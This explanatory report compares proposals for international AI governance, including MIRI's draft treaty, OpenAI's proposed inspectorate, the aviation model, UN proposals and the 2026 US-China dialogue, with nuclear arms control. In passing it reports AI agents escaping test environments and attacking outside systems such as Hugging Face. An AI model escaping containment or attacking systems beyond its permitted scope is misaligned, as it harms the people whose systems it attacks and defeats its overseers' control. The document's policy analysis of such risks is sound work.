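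The agency's structure and challenge inspections are modeled on those of the OPCW, which enforces the chemical weapons ban. A country would have to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the agency's 15-member council agreed. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so an AI inspection would be harder to start. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. In MIRI's paper, by contrast, the United States and China would be the council's first members, and others would join later.

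A country could leave, as it can under the NPT, but with a year's notice instead of three months'. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would prevent a state from building up its capacity under the treaty and then leaving with it, as North Korea did under the NPT.

If a country broke the rules, the council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities, even in a country that had never joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about whether it permits striking first. The draft forbids members to retaliate against a justified strike, but this would not bind a country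 outside the treaty. The arrangement resembles MAIM, the plan to deter rivals with the threat of sabotage, except that governments would agree in advance on what was forbidden and inspectors could check the facts before anyone attacked.

MIRI's researchers admit other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and don't think milder rules would prevent it. They also argue that the ban has to be worldwide. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

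Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, made a similar proposal in Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that "trust but verify". The group would monitor the supply of chips and watch large data centres by satellite, and could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any country outside it that tried to build superintelligence. He doesn't mention military attacks. He sets no limit on training, so governments would still have to decide which projects count as attempts to build superintelligence. MIRI answers that question with a low limit, because nobody knows how much training would be enough to produce superintelligence.

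| Proposal | What it controls | What triggers the rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter, 2026 | How developers contain models that can hack | Developing or testing such a model | Independent overseers, with a register of incidents | No penalty described |
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Superintelligence projects | A level of capability or compute, not yet set | International inspectors and auditors | Restrictions on deployment |
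| Chips for Peace | Advanced AI in member states, and outsiders' ability to undercut them | Members' own laws | Mainly national regulators | Probably loss of chips and shared benefits |
| NPT+ | The spread of dangerous AI and its use | Acquiring it, or using it in a forbidden way | Inspectors, if it follows the NPT | Probably sanctions, as with the NPT |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training, chips and research | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or more than 16 H100s in one group | An international agency and national intelligence services | Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack |
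| ControlAI's proposal | Superintelligence | An attempt to build it, not defined | Member states | Export controls and sanctions |

### One training run under two sets of rules

Suppose a company begins a training run of 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would occupy about 350 H100s for 90 days. For a fair comparison, suppose also that governments have set the threshold for both OpenAI's inspectorate and MIRI's treaty at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

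Under the inspectorate, a company can legally cross the threshold, but doing so brings it under the agency's authority. Inspectors visit the data centre, auditors check how well it protects the model weights, and testers examine the finished model. The training run would probably continue, because the powers OpenAI's leaders listed don't clearly include stopping one. If the tests showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the agency could restrict who used it.

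If the company released the model anyway, the agency would have to turn to the company's government. If that government sided with the company and the agency followed the IAEA's procedure, the agency would report the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any action against one of its own companies.

Under MIRI's treaty, the same run is illegal from the start. The company could ask for an exemption, which needs approval from two-thirds of the council. If it went ahead without one, inspectors would probably notice, because 350 chips are far above the limit for an unmonitored group. The government would have to report and halt the run, and could face sanctions if it refused.

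The draft also presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a company 10% over the limit would be in the same legal position as one openly trying to build it. Any member with credible evidence could take action against the site. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, which bombing 350 chips would almost certainly not be, but the member would make that judgement itself and the council would review it only afterwards. Few governments, however, would risk attacking a data centre in the United States or China, even if the treaty allowed it.

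A slightly smaller run, at 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would escape OpenAI's inspectorate, so the company would have a good reason to stay just below the threshold. MIRI's agency would still see the training code in advance and could monitor or pause the run. Supervising runs below the ban makes it matter less exactly where the ban starts, and OpenAI's inspectorate could adopt the same idea without banning anything.

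### The aviation alternative

The newsletter Regroup Playbook proposes the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a better model than the IAEA for regulating AI internationally. ICAO is the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel. More than 50 countries negotiated its founding treaty in Chicago in late 1944. The United States, which built most of the aircraft, wanted open skies, while Britain wanted an international authority to assign routes and control fares. The two countries never settled the dispute, and countries have mostly traded landing rights in separate deals since.

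The delegates did agree on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. National regulators enforce ICAO's standards, which now fill 19 annexes to the treaty.

Regroup Playbook gives several reasons for preferring this model:

- People use AI every day, as they do air travel, whereas governments kept nuclear technology behind locked doors from the beginning.
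- AI is easy to copy and modify, so inspectors can't count it as they count uranium.
- Countries can agree on safety rules while leaving disputes about export controls and access to compute for separate deals.
- Accident investigators don't try to assign legal blame, so pilots and airlines can report mistakes without fearing that their reports will be used against them in court. Regulators still punish gross negligence.

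Protected reporting is the most useful idea here, because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from testing their models. Aviation shows that a dangerous industry can collect honest reports and still punish recklessness. The point about copying is weaker, because it applies only to finished models.

Aviation rules also have an effective penalty. The United States can stop airlines from adding American flights if their home country doesn't meet ICAO's standards, and the EU bans some airlines entirely, so airlines that want to fly abroad have good reason to follow the rules. A country could similarly refuse to let companies sell AI models that had failed an agreed test. But this would protect a country less than banning an unsafe airline does. An airline that only flies at home mostly endangers its own passengers and people below, while AI agents that escape from a test can attack computers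 in countries where the model was never sold.

The deeper difference is that governments in 1944 all wanted common technical rules, since no country gains from having its own signals for pilots. The ICAO model suits incident reports, common tests and safety procedures, which every government has some reason to want, but it has no obvious way to restrain a state that thinks it can win an AI race. The United States and China could still negotiate limits on the largest training runs separately, much as countries negotiate landing rights outside ICAO.

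### What governments proposed at the United Nations

National leaders and delegates mentioned AI in 128 of their 194 speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

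Guterres called for an AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Regroup Playbook lists governments' main proposals: global principles from Britain, a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore, compulsory testing and incident reports from Germany and Singapore, and an agreement on autonomous weapons from Austria.

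The proposal closest to the IAEA came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders signed on 21 September, asks companies to accept independent evaluation and compulsory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

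As described, this institution would be weaker than the IAEA or the agency OpenAI's leaders proposed, because it could call a meeting but not stop a training run. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' call is not binding and sets no thresholds. More than 30 countries eventually supported it, but the United States and China did not sign, and Trump told the Assembly that his country would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

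Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards five days later. He suggested two models, the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He would begin with comparable tests and incident reports, because countries don't trust one another enough for more. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by 23 November urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. The proposal leaves open whether countries would have to accept one another's evaluations and whether any international body could enforce the rules.

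In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and negotiate specific limits later. This worked well for the ozone layer. The 1985 convention set no limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The 1992 climate convention also led to binding limits, in 1997, but the United States never ratified them. An AI convention that started with incident reports might develop either way.

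AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks this approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says negotiating a global agreement will take years while companies carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Governments needn't wait for a treaty to do this, but those laws wouldn't bind a developer in a country that chose not to enforce them. Threats of prison could also make developers hide incidents that others need to learn about, unless the law protected honest reports, as aviation rules do.

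In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft concerns the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and economic development and would not create an inspectorate. Several opponents, including Canada, objected mainly to the procedure, so the vote is a poor measure of support for a safety treaty. The Assembly was far less divided in February, when it appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

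The Assembly's next scheduled step is an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Britain also plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. More than 200 scientists, former leaders and AI company employees proposed a faster schedule in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, they wanted governments to agree on red lines, or things AI must never do, and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" working by the end of 2026. They didn't specify what the red lines should be, and governments have yet to agree on any.

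## Whether states would agree, and what the comparison does to policy

An AI treaty could start without most countries, but not without the United States and China, whose companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Both governments would have to want limits, believe that the other would keep them, and be able to impose them on their own companies. Washington and Moscow reached similar agreements to limit nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison reply that unusual conditions made those agreements possible, and some add that talking about AI as if it were a bomb makes a new agreement less likely.

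### What made the nuclear agreements possible

Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, set out the political objection in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. Minval Politika printed the essay in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian. They argue that the comparison overstates what nuclear treaties achieved, because much of what people credit to them came from pressure, cost or luck. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, for example, by offering access to its markets and threatening to end military support. Switzerland found its programme too expensive. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

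One of their examples is doubtful. They write that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, but the secret programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 grew mostly after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Panda and LaRoche also say that AI has had no Hiroshima, no event that turned fear into political action. Officials in Washington were alarmed when AI models escaped from test environments in 2026, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. Panda and LaRoche therefore doubt that such incidents alone can produce lasting pressure for oversight. They think waiting for something worse would be too dangerous.

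Hiroshima did not quickly lead to arms control. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing. The Baruch Plan failed the next year, and the NPT didn't open for signature until 1968. Agreement came much faster after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which very few people died. Within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A near miss can therefore push states to agree, even without a catastrophe. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what they had nearly suffered, and nobody can say with the same confidence what would have happened if the agents of July 2026 had been more capable.

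Private ownership is a clearer difference between AI and nuclear technology, because companies compete for profit and move faster than regulators. But state control of nuclear technology was partly a choice. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, and Congress made fissile material government property in 1946.

Governments have also made treaties that bind private industry. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants, and the main American chemical trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly because its members would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. But a limit on training would restrict what AI companies sell, whereas the chemical weapons ban cost chemical companies almost no sales. Some AI companies might still support a limit, since a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals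 do has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND instead argue that the NPT came about because the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By the mid-1960s Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, so neither side could expect to win a war. Both also wanted to keep the bomb away from other countries, and Moscow especially wanted to keep it from West Germany.

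AI makes the United States and China vulnerable in some of the same ways. Agents that escaped from an American laboratory could attack Chinese hospitals, and an engineered virus would spread in both countries. But the country that is behind has more to fear from the other's best models. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the two governments should find it easier to cooperate against accidents and terrorists than to limit their own AI development, and their agreements in 2026 fit that pattern.

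The NPT could also succeed for a long time without some of the great powers, because it mainly restrained other countries. China and France joined only in 1992, as Panda and LaRoche point out. An agreement to restrain the leading AI developers would have much less effect without China.

A willing American president might not be enough either. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which in 1999 voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the nuclear deal with Iran. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says domestic and international politics have been the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements, although the available technology has also limited what inspectors could do.

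LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The US government can't promise China that American companies will obey a limit if no law requires them to. But domestic politicians often refuse to restrain their own companies unless foreign ones accept the same restraint, so an effort limited to national law could stall without a treaty.

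### Whether fear could work again

People who draw a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record argue that governments accepted limits out of fear, and that warnings about AI might lead them to do so again. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who argue against copying nuclear governance in their Chatham House article, name deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for founding the IAEA and negotiating the NPT.

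The taboo against using nuclear weapons took time to form. In 1955 President Eisenhower still said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Protests, radioactive fallout and years of diplomacy changed how people thought about these weapons.

Fear of a disaster that had never happened also contributed to arms control. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Four years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev's reforms mattered more than any film, but the episode suggests that people can take a forecast seriously without living through the disaster. However, people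 in the 1980s knew that the missiles existed and would work, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence and experts disagree about how one would behave.

Some politicians have responded to such warnings. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

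A taboo also needs a recognisable act to forbid. Everyone can tell when a government has exploded a nuclear weapon over a city, but there is no agreed test for whether a company has built a superintelligence. Letting a machine decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon is easier to define, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government had done it. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.

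Fear can also lead to brinkmanship. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies standing in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to light one on purpose, but each can behave recklessly enough to frighten the other. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both crash if neither swerves.

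In Chicken, the player who seems less afraid has the advantage. A government that wants its rival to slow down first would have a reason to hide its fear, which would make an agreement based on shared fear harder to reach. But Chicken describes the competition over AI only if both governments think a two-way race is worse than losing. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he doesn't. Kluth believes that as long as Beijing is slightly behind, it sees no way to ease off without losing.

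### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks (2026).

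After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a separate channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines that far exceed humans. China said in its statement that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control".

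Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what information each side would provide. Suppose agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but only if they knew about it. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A government that had ordered a real attack could give the same excuse, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' records or a report from outside investigators.

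In November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed, when they met in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the idea, but he thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. The reported understanding contains no such definition. The two leaders probably meant more than having an officer approve a machine's list of targets in ten seconds, though that officer would still be involved in the decision.

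Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather have experts work out now how such an error could start or prolong a war.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit its most capable AI models. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that "we have to watch it". His government restricts China's access to advanced chips but allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Chips are one of the few things the United States could offer China in exchange for limits. Selling them before a deal leaves it with less to offer, but refusing to sell gives China more reason to make its own.

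At home, Trump has relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord under which the companies would police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. China would have little reason to treat it as a limit on American AI, since a company could stop complying whenever it chose.

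### Confidence-building instead of arms control

War on the Rocks classifies the American and Chinese steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals communicate and understand what the other is doing. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what rivals may build or deploy, and usually includes a way to check compliance. The new dialogue and channel have no verification or enforcement, don't restrain either country's development of AI, and leave the balance of power unchanged.

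According to War on the Rocks, arms control for AI would be difficult because cheating would be hard to detect, governments would not want to reveal what they could do, and they don't yet know which military advantages they would be giving up. The great powers have also shown little interest in new arms agreements since New START expired.

But both countries want to avoid an accidental war. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started one between them in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. If so, this was closer to an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis than anything that happened at Hugging Face was.

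The Cold War hotline shows what such measures can do. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings with Moscow. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to computer security. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interfering in the American election. The hotline let him deliver the warning quickly but gave him no way to make Putin heed it.

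Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks warns that the talks can become an end in themselves, but says a broken promise can at least give early warning of trouble.

A hotline may lead to stronger agreements, though not necessarily soon. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. If an AI agreement also came nine years after the incident channel, it would arrive in 2035. By then, developers would probably have found ways to train models as capable as today's best with far fewer chips.

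Experts can shorten the delay by preparing before politicians are ready. Panda and McKeon advise AI specialists to do the technical work on verification now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. American and Soviet scientists did work of this kind in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to find out whether it could judge the size accurately. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check it.

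They also warn that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of checking. The IAEA looks for signs that a country is using a civil programme to make weapons, while arms control lets rivals check that each is keeping to limits both have accepted. Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from the first kind, but a limit on American and Chinese training would need the second. Methods for the second kind vary widely. The treaty on medium-range missiles allowed highly intrusive inspections, whereas the planned worldwide ban on nuclear tests relies on a network of remote sensors.

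### Whether the comparison encourages a race

Someone who thinks AI is like the atomic bomb may conclude that states should control it, or that their own country should build it first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites American officials who drew the second conclusion. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

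The original Manhattan Project gives reason to be wary of racing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. Gibbons recounts that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project carried on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China shows little sign of trying to be first to superintelligence, the United States could repeat the mistake of racing against a rival that isn't really competing.

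A defender of the American atomic bomb programme could answer that nobody knew in 1939 that it would prove unnecessary, and that a Germany with the only bomb would have been far worse than a needless programme. The same reasoning appeals to governments today, but it is less persuasive for superintelligence, because a government has less reason to expect that it could control a superintelligence than the Americans had to expect that they could control their bomb.

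The comparison is probably not the main cause of the AI race, since AI companies would compete for customers and investors without it. A leader can even make the comparison while offering to share the technology, as Vladimir Putin did in 2017. He said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but that Russia would share its AI knowledge as it shared its nuclear technology.

Gibbons doesn't reject the comparison either, and finds it useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help others harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors. Nuclear-armed states also guard their weapons closely, whereas AI companies depend on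 wide use of their products. She concludes that governments need to regulate all the companies and may have to delay some releases, which is almost the opposite of a Manhattan Project.

### Secrecy, worst cases and neglected harms

A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would also be secret, and secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then President Kennedy had sped up the American programme. Secret AI projects could lead governments to overestimate their rivals in the same way. Companies still need to keep their model weights secret, but they can tell governments how large their training runs are and what has gone wrong.

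CISAC argues more broadly that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the AI Frontiers article against a non-proliferation model, thinks the comparison also raises expectations too high. A government that waits for an AI version of the NPT might neglect rules for AI in medicine or banking that it could pass this year. That would be a mistake, but legislators can usually work on both at once.

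Writing for Chatham House in June 2023, Afina and Lewis argued that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that hypothetical fears were drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which they said had been a known and measurable danger to human existence from early on.

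Governments knew much less than that when they made the main nuclear agreements. Scientists first described nuclear winter in the early 1980s, more than a decade after the NPT came into force, so its negotiators acted without knowing how many people a large nuclear war might starve. Afina and Lewis also wanted an international body to gather evidence about AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN's scientific panel on AI now has much the same task. The panel's concern about loss of control makes that danger harder to dismiss as a distraction, although it doesn't make discrimination any less serious.

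### What researchers have measured

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In experiments published in 2025, they showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, some described current problems such as discrimination, and others described the benefits of AI. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current problems, which remained their greater concern.

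These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of Afina and Lewis's charge, but they don't settle the matter, because they tested warnings of catastrophe in general and not the nuclear comparison. Ordinary people can also worry about several problems at once more easily than a parliament can legislate on them or a charity can fund work on them.

Psychologists disagree about how much a metaphor can change people's views on policy. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that readers were more likely to favour tougher policing when a text described crime as a beast than as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up study. An official who spends months on AI policy has many more sources of information than a volunteer reading one paragraph, so even the first result is weak evidence of how metaphors affect governments.

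Supporters of the comparison say it also helps by widening the range of policies that governments will consider. Hatz documents how scholars use it for this purpose but does not measure its effect on officials. The diplomacy of 2026 shows some signs of an effect. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed international institution for AI to the IAEA, and China's September statement on human control echoed the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But diplomats might have reached similar positions through comparisons with aviation or medicine, or in response to that summer's incidents. The calls for a new Manhattan Project are similarly inconclusive evidence of the opposite effect, since the officials who made them may have wanted a large AI programme anyway.
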